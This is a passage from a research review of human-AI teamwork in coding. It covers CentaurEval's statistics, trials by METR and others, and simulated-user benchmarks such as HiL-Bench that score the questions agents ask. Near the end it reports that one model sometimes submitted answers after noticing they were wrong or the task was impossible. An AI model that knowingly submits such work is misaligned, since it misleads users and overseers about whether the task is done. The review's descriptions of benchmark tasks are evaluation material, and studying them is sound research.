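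Luo and colleagues report a much smaller p-value of 0.00739, which comes from a sign test. This test compares each person's results in the two conditions and ignores anyone who did equally well in both. It then asks whether the remaining people split more unevenly than coin flips would. Working backwards, 0.00739 is what a two-sided sign test gives if 13 people did better with Copilot and two did worse:

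$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{15}{0}+\binom{15}{1}+\binom{15}{2}}{2^{15}} = \frac{242}{32{,}768} \approx 0.00739$$

This split was calculated from the p-value, but it also fits the pass counts. If 13 people each passed one more task with Copilot and two each passed one fewer, the net gain is 11, which is the difference between 17 and 28.

On this reconstruction, the other 30 participants each passed as many tasks alone as with Copilot. At least 15 of them must have passed none of their four tasks, because there were only 45 passes in total. The tasks were therefore too hard for at least a third of the group, with or without Copilot.

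If one of the 13 had done worse with Copilot instead of better, the p-value would have been 0.035, and if two had, it would have been 0.12. The reported p-value is slightly above the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for new causal claims.

Another way to judge the study is by its statistical power, the chance that it would detect a real effect of a given size. Suppose the true pass rates are p_H = 0.1889 for people alone and p_T = 0.3111 for teams. With independent attempts, the number needed in each condition for 80% power is:

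$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_H(1-p_H)+p_T(1-p_T)\,]}{(p_T-p_H)^2} \approx 193$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With 90 independent attempts per condition, the chance of detecting the difference would be slightly under half.

Testing the same people in both conditions reduces the number needed. A strong programmer tends to pass more tasks both with and without Copilot, and comparing people with themselves removes much of that variation. Let D be the number of tasks a person passes with Copilot minus the number they pass alone. Its variance is:

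$$\text{Var}(D) = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_H^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_T\sigma_H$$

Here σ_T and σ_H measure how much people's scores vary in the team and unaided conditions, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores. The higher the correlation, the less D varies and the fewer people the study needs. If the split of 13 and two is right, D has an average of 0.24 and a variance of 0.27. About 36 people would then be enough for 80% power, with 72 attempts per condition instead of 193.

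By this calculation, 45 people were enough, but the calculation assumes the true effect is as large as the observed one. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. Anyone repeating the study would be wise to plan for a smaller gain and recruit more people.

Pairing also doesn't control for differences between templates. Several people attempted each template, so one unusually easy problem could have affected several results. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) uses a statistical model that accounts for task difficulty while estimating people's ability alone and with AI. It applies the model to a larger dataset (n = 667) and finds that these are distinct abilities. The *CentaurEval* experiment gave each person two tasks in each condition, which is too little data to separate them.

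### How one team solved Clickomania

The most detailed account of a team at work is about Clickomania, the grid puzzle whose rule for empty columns appears only in the code of a slow prototype. The participant first let the agent try alone. It copied the prototype's brute-force search, which took too long, and got the rule for empty columns wrong.

After discussing the task's constraints with the agent, the participant told it to ignore the prototype's search and use a greedy method that scans the board for a matching pair, removes it, and starts again until no pairs remain. This was sensible because the task doesn't require the best sequence of moves. But the program rescanned the entire board after every removal and was still too slow.

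The agent then suggested keeping a queue of places to check and, after each removal, adding only the rows and columns that the falling pieces had changed. On a 100-by-100 board, for example, a full scan covers 10,000 squares, while a few rows and columns contain only a few hundred. The participant approved, and the agent wrote about 200 lines of code to handle the falling pieces and the edges of the board. The participant found most of the remaining bugs, the agent corrected them, and the program passed every test.

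Both partners clearly contributed, but the agent may not have needed this particular help. The participant's main insight was that a full search was unnecessary, and the agent might have realized this if someone had just told it to try a faster method. In the PAIR-Bench experiments, some models improved a good deal when they got extra turns without hints. Luo and colleagues also chose this case to illustrate their argument. The participant had worked mainly in Chinese, and they translated and condensed his messages and polished the agent's reply.

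### How other teams succeeded and failed

Based on the logs and participants' comments, Luo and colleagues report that successful teams divided the work in a similar way on medium and hard tasks. The person worked out what the task required and chose a direction, and the agent refined the approach and wrote most of the code. On easy tasks, people could often solve the main problem themselves, so the agent mainly saved them time.

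Some teams failed because the person accepted the agent's misreading of the task. For example, both might adopt the prototype's brute-force method without questioning it. In other cases the person had the right idea but left the agent alone for too long. One example in the analysis is letting it pursue a wrong approach for over 40 minutes of the 60-minute limit before looking at the results.

People working alone often failed because they had to interpret the requirements, plan a solution and write all the code within the hour. Some also didn't know a suitable algorithm, so more time might not have helped them. The analysis describes typical patterns but doesn't count them, so it can't show which kind of failure was most common.

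### Is the agent a reasoning partner?

Luo and colleagues argue that agents are becoming "co-reasoning partners" that help to choose a strategy as well as carry it out. Their evidence comes largely from a questionnaire that participants filled in after the tasks. They compare the 15 best performers with the whole group, but the difference is easier to see when those 15 are set against the other 30:

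| How participants said they used the AI | Top 15 | Other 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming or exploring strategies | 14 (93%) | 22 (73%) |
| Suggesting a fundamentally different approach | 12 (80%) | 11 (37%) |
| Explaining concepts or trade-offs | 10 (67%) | 23 (77%) |
| Writing repetitive or utility code | 15 (100%) | 30 (100%) |
| Implementing a specific function | 13 (87%) | 26 (87%) |
| Debugging | 15 (100%) | 26 (87%) |
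| Refactoring or optimising code | 6 (40%) | 23 (77%) |

The top performers were much more likely to say that the AI had suggested a fundamentally different approach. Such suggestions may have helped them succeed, but better programmers may also be quicker to recognise a good suggestion, and people may be more likely to remember one that worked. The questionnaire counted switching to another key library as a different approach, so some of these answers may refer to fairly modest changes. Luo and colleagues say that experts found the same pattern in the logs of high performers, but they describe that analysis only in general terms.

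On a five-point scale, participants were 1.60 points more confident in their solutions with Copilot. Their mental effort fell by only 0.51 points on average, and this change varied widely between people. They rated their trust in the AI's code at 4.09 out of 5 and in its explanations at 4.22. Yet teams failed 62 of their 90 attempts, and if the reconstruction from the sign test is right, only 13 people passed more tasks with Copilot than without it.

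Programmers can misjudge an AI tool's effect in either direction. In METR's trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had added 19%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier Copilot trial, in which participants underestimated how much faster the tool had made them. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, advises researchers to distinguish perceived gains from observed or statistically tested ones. The pass rates in the *CentaurEval* experiment are therefore better evidence that Copilot helped than the questionnaire is, but they don't show whose ideas led to the improvement.

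### More computation and a narrow group of people

Another problem with comparing teams to the AI alone is that the agent did far more work in a team. Teams used an average of 2.2 million tokens per task, compared with 0.5 million for the AI alone. They averaged 57 to 70 turns, depending on difficulty, or about one a minute if they used the full hour. The agent alone took two to five minutes on average.

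Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the teams' success. Claude Sonnet 4 passed only 3.11% of the instances even with ten attempts at each. At its usual rate, ten attempts would use about 5 million tokens, more than twice as many as a team used. But fresh attempts may repeat the same misunderstanding, whereas an agent in a long conversation can learn from its mistakes.

The stopping rule also put the agent at a disadvantage. The agent's solo runs ended once the visible tests passed, whereas a person could keep going and try the code on a larger dataset.

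A fairer baseline would give the agent an hour and the same number of tokens, with a script that sends fixed prompts such as "check the requirements again" or "test this on a larger input". If the agent still failed, that would be stronger evidence that the participants contributed judgement and not just more attempts.

The sample was also narrow. All 45 participants identified as East Asian and were between 19 and 26 years old, with an average age of 21.4. More than half had or were studying for an undergraduate degree, and participants had completed about 1.5 internships on average. This similarity may reduce some random variation, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it limits how far the results apply to professional developers and people from other backgrounds.

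Some features of this group could have made Copilot look more useful. About 84% of participants used language models for coding every day, so they may have been out of practice at working without them. The researchers counter that students often program unaided in exams and on practice sites. The instructions were also long and in English, so Copilot may have helped participants who read more easily in another language. The Clickomania participant had an excellent English reading score but still preferred to discuss the task in Chinese.

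The effect could be larger for experienced developers, who might recognise a misleading prototype immediately and make better use of the agent, or smaller, because they might need the agent less. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one particular configuration. In this experiment, the configuration was students and recent graduates using Claude Sonnet 4 in Copilot in 2025, on tasks with a one-hour limit.

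### Augmentation, synergy and necessity

The experiment is reasonable evidence of augmentation, since people passed more tasks with Copilot than without it. The size of the improvement is uncertain. If the reconstruction of individual results is right, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gain runs from about 4 to 20 percentage points.

Teams also achieved synergy, meaning they did better than both people alone and the AI alone. Their lead over the AI is much too large to be due to chance, even when the AI had technical repairs (31.11% against 2.89%). But this lead is weak evidence about human-AI teams in general, because the designers had selected the templates on which this same model failed.

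The evidence that the tasks require collaboration is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 rarely solved them alone in the software that Luo and colleagues used, so it did need help there. But people solved nearly a fifth of the tasks without AI, including more than a third of the easy ones, although the *CentaurEval* abstract suggests that the tasks are intractable for them.

Some templates may still require both partners, but two unaided attempts at each are too few to identify them. If people had a 19% chance of solving a template, both attempts would fail 66% of the time. To be 95% confident that people solve a template less than 10% of the time, researchers would need about 29 unaided attempts, all of them failures. Testing all 45 templates this way would take about 1,300 attempts, compared with the 90 in this experiment.

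Teams of a person and an agent passed only 28 attempts, so they left at least 17 of the 45 templates unsolved within the one-hour limit. These tasks were possible, since the expert reviewers had solved sample instances of every template.

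## Other experiments with human participants

*CentaurEval* compared human-AI teams to people working alone and to an agent working alone. Most other experiments leave out one of these baselines, and in several, participants could have finished the task without AI. These experiments are weaker evidence that a task needs both a human and an AI, but they reveal more about the kinds of help an agent can use and how collaboration goes wrong.

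### Help at each stage of a contest problem

Competitive programming involves solving short algorithmic problems under strict limits on time and memory. *ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 8,320 such problems from two contest sites and divides the work into four stages: understanding the problem, planning a solution, writing the code and debugging it. At each stage, a helper comments on the model's work for up to ten rounds.

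In the large-scale runs, OpenAI's o1-mini simulated the user helping the models. As a "student" it relied on its own knowledge, and as a "teacher" it could also consult the dataset's notes and correct solutions. Twelve models working alone solved an average of 23.3% of the problems published after their training data ended. They solved 26.4% with the student's help and 32.6% with the teacher's.

Feedback on the code helped most, and feedback on understanding the problem helped least. The models already summarised the requirements with 90% to 96% accuracy, so there was little left to explain. They were worse at planning, choosing the right algorithm for only 41% of the hard problems. Feedback on the code was also the longest and could nearly give away the answer. In one example, the teacher describes almost every step of a solution. According to a rough calculation by Yang and colleagues,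 feedback on planning may help more per word.

These simulated teams did worse than their helper did alone, so the result would not have counted as augmentation if the helper had been a person. By itself, o1-mini solved 59.3% of unseen problems, while GPT-4o solved 42.0% with o1-mini as its student helper and 48.8% with o1-mini as its teacher.

Yang and colleagues also tested human helpers, five computer science graduate students, but only at the debugging stage. GPT-4 Turbo wrote solutions to 300 unseen problems and first tried to correct them using error messages and comments from o1-mini. The students then pointed out the remaining errors in writing, without editing the code. The last column below gives o1-mini's results when working alone on a different, larger set of unseen problems.

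| Problems | GPT-4 Turbo before debugging | After automatic debugging | After human debugging | o1-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 73% | 92% | 81% |
| Medium | 27% | 33% | 65% | 67% |
| Hard | 6% | 8% | 29% | 31% |
| All | 33% | 38% | 62% | 59% |

The students were much better than o1-mini at finding errors. Of the errors they pointed out, 81% were real, compared with 23% for automatic debugging. GPT-4 Turbo usually fixed an error once it had been correctly identified, succeeding 87% of the time after a student's comment and 75% after an automatic one. The model mainly needed help finding its errors, which gives some support for building collaborative tasks around failure localisation.

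Yang and colleagues describe the result as a "powerful synergy", but they report no human-alone condition, and the students might have solved many of the problems themselves. The dataset includes correct solutions as a reference for human helpers, so the students may also have had an advantage that ordinary colleagues lack. Each exchange ended as soon as the code passed every test, so the pair could tell after each round whether an error remained.

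o1-mini, released less than a year after GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well alone on medium and hard problems as GPT-4 Turbo did with a student's help.

### People and agents in a shared workspace

Users often leave preferences or knowledge out of their first request, whereas contest problems come with complete instructions. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) studies three tasks where this happens: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. Only the data analysis involves programming. The person and the agent share a workspace, and either can edit it or send a message at any time.

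In the study with real users, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. Users compared each result with the work of an autonomous agent that had received only the opening request. They preferred the human-AI team's travel plan 86% of the time, its data analysis 74% and its related-work section 66%.

These win rates show that people improved the results, but there are several possible reasons. The autonomous agent never learned the users' preferences, and without a full-information condition, we don't know how well it would have done with them. In the data analysis, people mostly contributed by asking further questions, so the team answered questions that the autonomous agent never received. Participants also judged work they had helped produce, which may have made them more generous. The main results include no human-alone condition.

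The teams' advantage was less consistent when users were simulated and had a limit of 30 steps. Shao and colleagues scored quality only for finished tasks, and teams finished fewer than agents working alone. For GPT-4o, collaboration raised the average quality of finished travel plans from 0.59 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it lowered the share of plans finished from 87% to 74%. If unfinished plans count as zero, collaboration lowers the average from 0.52 to 0.49. The same adjustment turns a small gain in data analysis into a small loss, although related-work sections still improve. Real users finished every task, so this problem doesn't affect the win rates.

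Three of the researchers also read all 150 sessions with real users and labelled the agent's failures. A session could contain several kinds.

| Type of failure | Share of sessions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 65% | The agent works without telling the user what it is doing |
| Situational awareness | 40% | The agent repeats a question the user has already answered |
| Planning | 39% | The agent repeats or skips steps |
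| Awareness of the environment | 28% | The agent ignores a limit of the tools it is using |
| Personalisation | 16% | The agent doesn't adapt to preferences the user has expressed |

A benchmark that scores only the final product would miss many of these failures, because a patient user can work around them.

The interface also matters. Shao and colleagues built a second version in which the person and the agent had to take turns, and had 20 professionals try both versions for each of two tasks, travel planning and data analysis. In both tasks, 70% preferred the version without turns. Average satisfaction with the data analysis was 4.25 out of 5 without turns and 3.55 with them. The agent was the same in both versions, so a low team score may be partly due to the interface.

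### A puzzle that neither partner can solve alone

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a non-coding task with a much stronger guarantee that both partners are necessary. A "Helper" sees a target pattern of four pieces but can't move anything, while a "Worker" has 24 similar-looking pieces but can't see the target. Even ignoring rotation, there are 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 = 255,024 ways to put four of the pieces into four places, so a Worker who guesses has almost no chance of matching the target.

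The benchmark is meant to measure common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and know they share. For example, a person might first call a piece "the pink one with the black spiral", then just "the spiral" once both partners know which piece that is. Common ground is hard to observe directly, so Poelitz and colleagues validated their benchmark against decades of experiments on pairs of people. They listed the patterns such pairs typically show, had people do the puzzle with GPT-4.1, and checked which patterns reappeared.

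Forty adults recruited online took part. Half played the Helper and half the Worker. Half of the participants in each role worked with a shared view, in which the Helper received pictures of the Worker's progress. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more that reused the same pieces.

| Pattern expected from human pairs | Result with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| A shared view leads to fewer errors | Reproduced |
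| The Helper's instructions get shorter with practice | Reproduced for human Helpers with a shared view, but not without one |
| Accuracy improves from puzzle to puzzle | Not reproduced |
| Without a shared view, partners talk more and make more clarifications and corrections | Not reproduced: they talked about as much, with fewer clarifications and corrections |
| Partners develop shared names for the pieces | Mostly not reproduced: few names were shared, although people adopted the ID numbers that GPT-4.1 used |

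The chat logs contain possible reasons why some of the patterns didn't appear. When one participant asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next piece. Another participant had to tell it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle.

Comparing the benchmark's results with earlier experiments works best for the findings that reappear. The benchmark clearly detects the benefit of a shared view, which earlier researchers had found with human pairs. A missing pattern is harder to interpret, because GPT-4.1 may be a poor partner or the task may not bring the pattern out. For example, many of the earlier experiments used speech, while this one used typed messages. Testing pairs of people with the same software would help to separate these explanations. The study also had only ten participants for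 each combination of role and view, so it could easily have missed moderate effects.

A coding benchmark could use the same method. Its designers could predict from research on human programmers that a shared view of the running program would help teams find bugs faster, then test whether this holds for human-AI teams.

### When programmers can manage without AI

In the remaining studies, programmers could do the tasks by themselves, and researchers measured whether AI made them more productive. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that score higher on solo benchmarks also help programmers more. The 243 participants, about 80% of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. They worked either without AI or with one of seven models, which offered code completions or answered questions in a chat window.

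The model saw the task description only if the programmer typed it in, so the programmer began with information the model lacked. This resembles a task that requires collaboration, but the programmer didn't need the model. Mozannar and colleagues had checked that an experienced programmer could finish each task in under 20 minutes, and that no model could solve all of them perfectly.

Without AI, participants spent an average of 400 seconds on each task. GPT-3.5 saved them 78 seconds, and CodeLlama-34b, an open model, saved 64, although only the saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. Participants took ten seconds longer with the weaker CodeLlama-7b. None of the models significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

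Users of models with higher benchmark scores tended to work faster, but not in proportion to the scores. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, the chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than that of CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster. The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% slower to 25% faster. Still, the result supports the argument for centaur evaluations that a large gap in how well models perform alone may matter little to the people who use them.

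People's preferences also didn't predict which model helped them more. They accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's completions and 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, but only CodeLlama-34b saved them time.

Experiments with larger, more realistic tasks have produced conflicting results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI features reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports that the 16 developers in METR's trial took 19% longer when they could use AI.

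METR's developers worked on real issues in open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed the issues in advance and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. The trial covered 246 issues, and METR measured the effect as:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

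A negative value means AI saved time. The raw averages give S = 34%, but the issues with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and adjusting for the developers' estimates lowered S to 19%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%.

Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. METR also found signs that AI slowed developers more on issues they knew well. Some developers said the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about the project.

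Designers of tasks that require collaboration want the person to contribute unwritten knowledge. The developers in this trial had plenty of it, and AI still slowed them down. An agent may need a person's knowledge even when the person would work faster without the agent.

A single trial with 16 people isn't enough to show how large such effects usually are. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates the results that repeated trials might produce if their true effects varied as much as those in medicine and economics do. Plausible results range from 55% less time to 193% more.

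### When programmers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

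Some developers refused to join the study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. The missing developers and tasks probably include some of those for which AI saves the most time, so METR thinks the true benefit is likely greater than its estimates.

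The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

The missing tasks are the most interesting ones for research on whether collaboration is necessary. If a task takes two hours with an agent and 20 without, a person needs help with it, at least under a normal deadline. A trial that lets developers choose their own tasks will tend to include fewer of these as AI tools improve.

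METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study published in November 2026, gave all participants the same task and randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

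In terms of the centaur production function, this experiment compares two models for the same amount of human time. Nobody has to work without AI, so the experiment avoids the main reason people refused to take part in the earlier trial. But because it only compares human-AI teams, it can't show whether the human or the AI would have succeeded alone.

### Teams compared with the better partner

Most of these experiments lack the separate human and AI scores needed to test for synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, which included only experiments that reported both, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023.

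On average, teams did worse than the better of the two partners. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would rank at about the 41st percentile among the better partners working alone. Results varied a good deal, and some teams beat both partners.

Working as a team reduced performance on decisions, such as choosing between diagnoses, but teams did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Programming involves both, because programmers create code and make many decisions about whether to accept the AI's suggestions. Most of the experiments concerned decisions and predate current coding agents, so the average result is a poor predictor of how a modern programming team would perform.

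Human-AI teams tended to outperform both the person and the AI working alone when the person was better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who know more than the AI can tell when to overrule it, while people who know less may overrule it when it is right.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Did designers select tasks the AI fails? | Main measure | Human participants | Missing condition |
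|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CentaurEval* | Yes | Success within an hour | 45 students and recent graduates | AI with full information |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Success | 5 graduate students | Human alone |
| Shao and colleagues | No | Users' preferences | 99 people with relevant skills or needs | Human alone |
| Poelitz and colleagues | No, but each partner lacks something essential | Exact match with the target | 40 adults recruited online | None needed, since neither partner can do the puzzle alone |
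| Mozannar and colleagues | No, but they checked that no model could solve the whole set perfectly | Time and number of tasks completed | 243 people, mostly students | AI alone, except in advance checks |
| METR's first trial | No | Time | 16 experienced developers | AI alone |

Task selection probably explains much of the contrast between *CentaurEval* and the meta-analysis. *CentaurEval* kept only templates that agents nearly always failed, which ensured that people would be the stronger partner, the situation in which Vaccaro and colleagues found gains. The developers in METR's first trial were also strong partners, but they could finish their issues without AI, so working with AI could improve only their speed.

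A study's conclusion can depend on whether it measures speed or success. In the *RealHumanEval* experiment, some models saved time without significantly increasing the number of tasks people completed. METR's first trial would have counted a team that took longer but wrote better code as a failure, although METR found little difference in quality between the two conditions. The meaning of "faster" can also change, because people take on different work once they have AI. METR distinguishes between AI's effects on the tasks people used to do, the tasks they do now, and the value of their work, and shows that the three can differ widely.

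Success rates have a similar complication, because the same improvement in ability produces different gains on easy and hard tasks. Riedl and Weidmann's statistical model deals with this by including the difficulty of each task. A simple model of this kind is:

$$\Pr(\text{person } i \text{ solves task } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here b is the task's difficulty and θ is the person's ability, which has one value when they work alone and another when they work with AI. Suppose AI raises someone's θ from 0 to 1. On a task with a difficulty of 0, their chance of success rises from 50% to 73%. On a task with a difficulty of 3, it rises only from 5% to 12%. A benchmark of very hard tasks could therefore make the same assistant look much less useful.

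The participants' experience also matters. METR's developers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an AI tool, and they had to check its work against high standards. Students facing an unfamiliar problem have more to gain from an agent that can apply the usual algorithms, but they may be worse at noticing its mistakes. No study here gave the same tasks and agent to both students and experienced developers, so the effect of experience can't be separated from the effects of different tasks and tools.

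## Benchmarks that replace the person with a simulated user

Because experiments with real participants are expensive and hard to repeat, many benchmark designers give the information missing from the task description to a simulated user. Every agent then works with the same partner, and evaluators can run a task with nobody to ask, with the simulated user, and with full information from the start. The results don't show how the agent would do with a real colleague, who may behave quite differently.

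### Turning a complete task into a conversation

Designers usually begin with a task that agents can already solve. They remove part of the description, give that part to a simulated user, and let the agent ask the user questions. Hidden tests then check the finished code as usual.

*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan et al., 2025) alters existing coding benchmarks so that a model has to get key information from a simulated user. The ten models tested often ranked differently on these interactive tasks than on the complete ones.

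*HiL-Bench*, by Trinh and colleagues, applies the same idea to 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of racing records. An agent can find the right table and write a working query, but it has no information about how many seconds count as quick. The simulated user gives the limit if the agent asks for it. An agent that chooses its own limit can still write a query that runs without errors, but the query will probably return the wrong number.

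The 300 tasks contain 1,131 such gaps. In 42% of them, a necessary value is missing, as with the pit stops. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", which users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

Most gaps become visible only when the agent starts work. To check this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks and let it ask questions but not look at the databases. It resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% with full access. An agent therefore can't do well by asking a standard list of questions at the start.

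*HiL-Bench* takes its programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks to be broken. This probably affects *HiL-Bench* less than other work that uses those tasks, because *HiL-Bench* includes only tasks that strong models could usually solve when given full information.

Other benchmarks build missing information into the task in different ways. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 100 real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, where clients' first requests already left out important details. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) spreads the requirements among the staff of a simulated software company. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original programming task and adds demands that suit a particular user, such as a student who wants the repair explained. Some collaborative benchmarks have no human role.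 *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, pairs two coding agents whose assigned features may conflict.

### Controlling what the simulated user says

A language model playing a user can make a benchmark's results unreliable by revealing too much or inventing answers. If it lists every missing requirement in reply to a vague question, the agent gets credit for a skill it didn't show. If it makes up a requirement, the agent may follow it and fail the hidden tests.

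Trinh and colleagues control the simulated user most strictly. It runs on Llama 3.3 70B and only decides whether a question is about one of the registered gaps. If it is, the agent receives an answer that a human annotator wrote in advance. Otherwise, the agent receives the words "irrelevant question". The agent can get at most one answer per question, and none for very broad questions.

This rules out invented answers, but the model can still misclassify a question. In a comparison with human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. If its errors were independent, an agent that asked one relevant question about each of four gaps would get all four answers on the first try 69% of the time (0.91⁴). The agent can reword a rejected question, but the reply doesn't indicate that the wording was the problem, whereas a human colleague would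 probably ask what the question meant.

In *SWE-Clar*, the simulated client writes its replies freely, but a supervisor model checks each one before the agent sees it. The supervisor has the same information as the client and looks for mistakes, omissions and details the agent didn't ask about. If it finds any, the client must revise the reply. Both the client and the supervisor are GPT-5.6 Luna, so the supervisor may miss errors because it misreads the requirements in the same way as the client.

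Wang and colleagues use a program called the controller to decide what the simulated user reveals, and GPT-6 Luna to write the user's messages. The controller tracks which requirements the user has disclosed and what the agent has permission to do. GPT-6 Luna can't add grading conditions, give permission on its own or move on to the next requirement. The designers fix every requirement and its acceptance criteria before the session begins.

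The simulated user can be wrong about the state of the work. In one session, the agent had repaired the code and run passing tests, but the simulated user's view of the changes was empty. The user asked for fresh evidence over three turns, so the agent repeatedly checked work it had already finished. The session still passed, but a benchmark that penalised long conversations would have lowered the agent's score because of a fault in the simulation.

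*SWE-CoWork* limits leaks by dividing knowledge among its 26 simulated colleagues, each with particular responsibilities, so no single answer can give away the whole assignment. In *HAS-Bench*, Wu and colleagues define what each participant can see, decide and do. Such control is harder when the simulated user actively helps. In *SWE-DIVE* (2026), for example, the user takes on a role and guides the agent towards completing the task, so a high score may partly reflect good guidance.

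### Scoring the questions

Hidden tests can't tell an agent that asked for a missing value from one that guessed it correctly, and they ignore how much of the user's time the agent took. Trinh and colleagues therefore also score the questions. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant to a gap, and *recall* is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. Their measure, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

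$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different gap. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its Ask-F1 is 67%. An agent that asks a single good question has a precision of 100% but a recall of 25%, so its Ask-F1 is 40%. An agent that asks 50 questions, 46 of them irrelevant, and resolves all four gaps has a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of about 15%.

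The agent that asks 50 questions gets the lowest score, yet it is the only one with all the information needed to pass the task. Ask-F1 is meant to penalise it, because answering 50 questions could take a person longer than doing the work. But the measure treats a wasted question and an unresolved gap as similar failures, even though an unresolved gap may ruin the program and a wasted question takes only a few seconds to answer. Ask-F1 is most useful alongside the pass rate.

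### Agents that can code but don't ask

Trinh and colleagues tested four models and counted a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Across both kinds of task, the models passed 75% to 89% with full information, 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask, and almost none when there was nobody to ask. The results differ a good deal between programming and databases:

| Model and type of task | Full information | Can ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
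|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, databases | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
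| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

Low recall is enough to explain most of the failures, because a task normally passes only if the agent resolves every gap. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the gaps in the database tasks, which have about four each. If it resolved each gap independently at that rate, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and at least one of three attempts would succeed on 36% of tasks, close to its actual pass rate of 39.3%.

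The two GPT models averaged only 1.5 and 1.8 questions per programming task. Every task has at least three gaps and each question can resolve only one, so they had little chance of resolving them all. Claude averaged 4.7 questions, but only about a quarter were relevant. It had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models on programming tasks, yet it passed the most of them.

Trinh and colleagues had another model classify what went wrong in more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models typically made a wrong assumption and carried on confidently, so having someone to ask barely changed their behaviour. Claude sometimes submitted an answer even after noticing that it was wrong or that the task was impossible. Gemini was more inclined to ask for help with databases, averaging 6.6 questions per task, but many were too broad.

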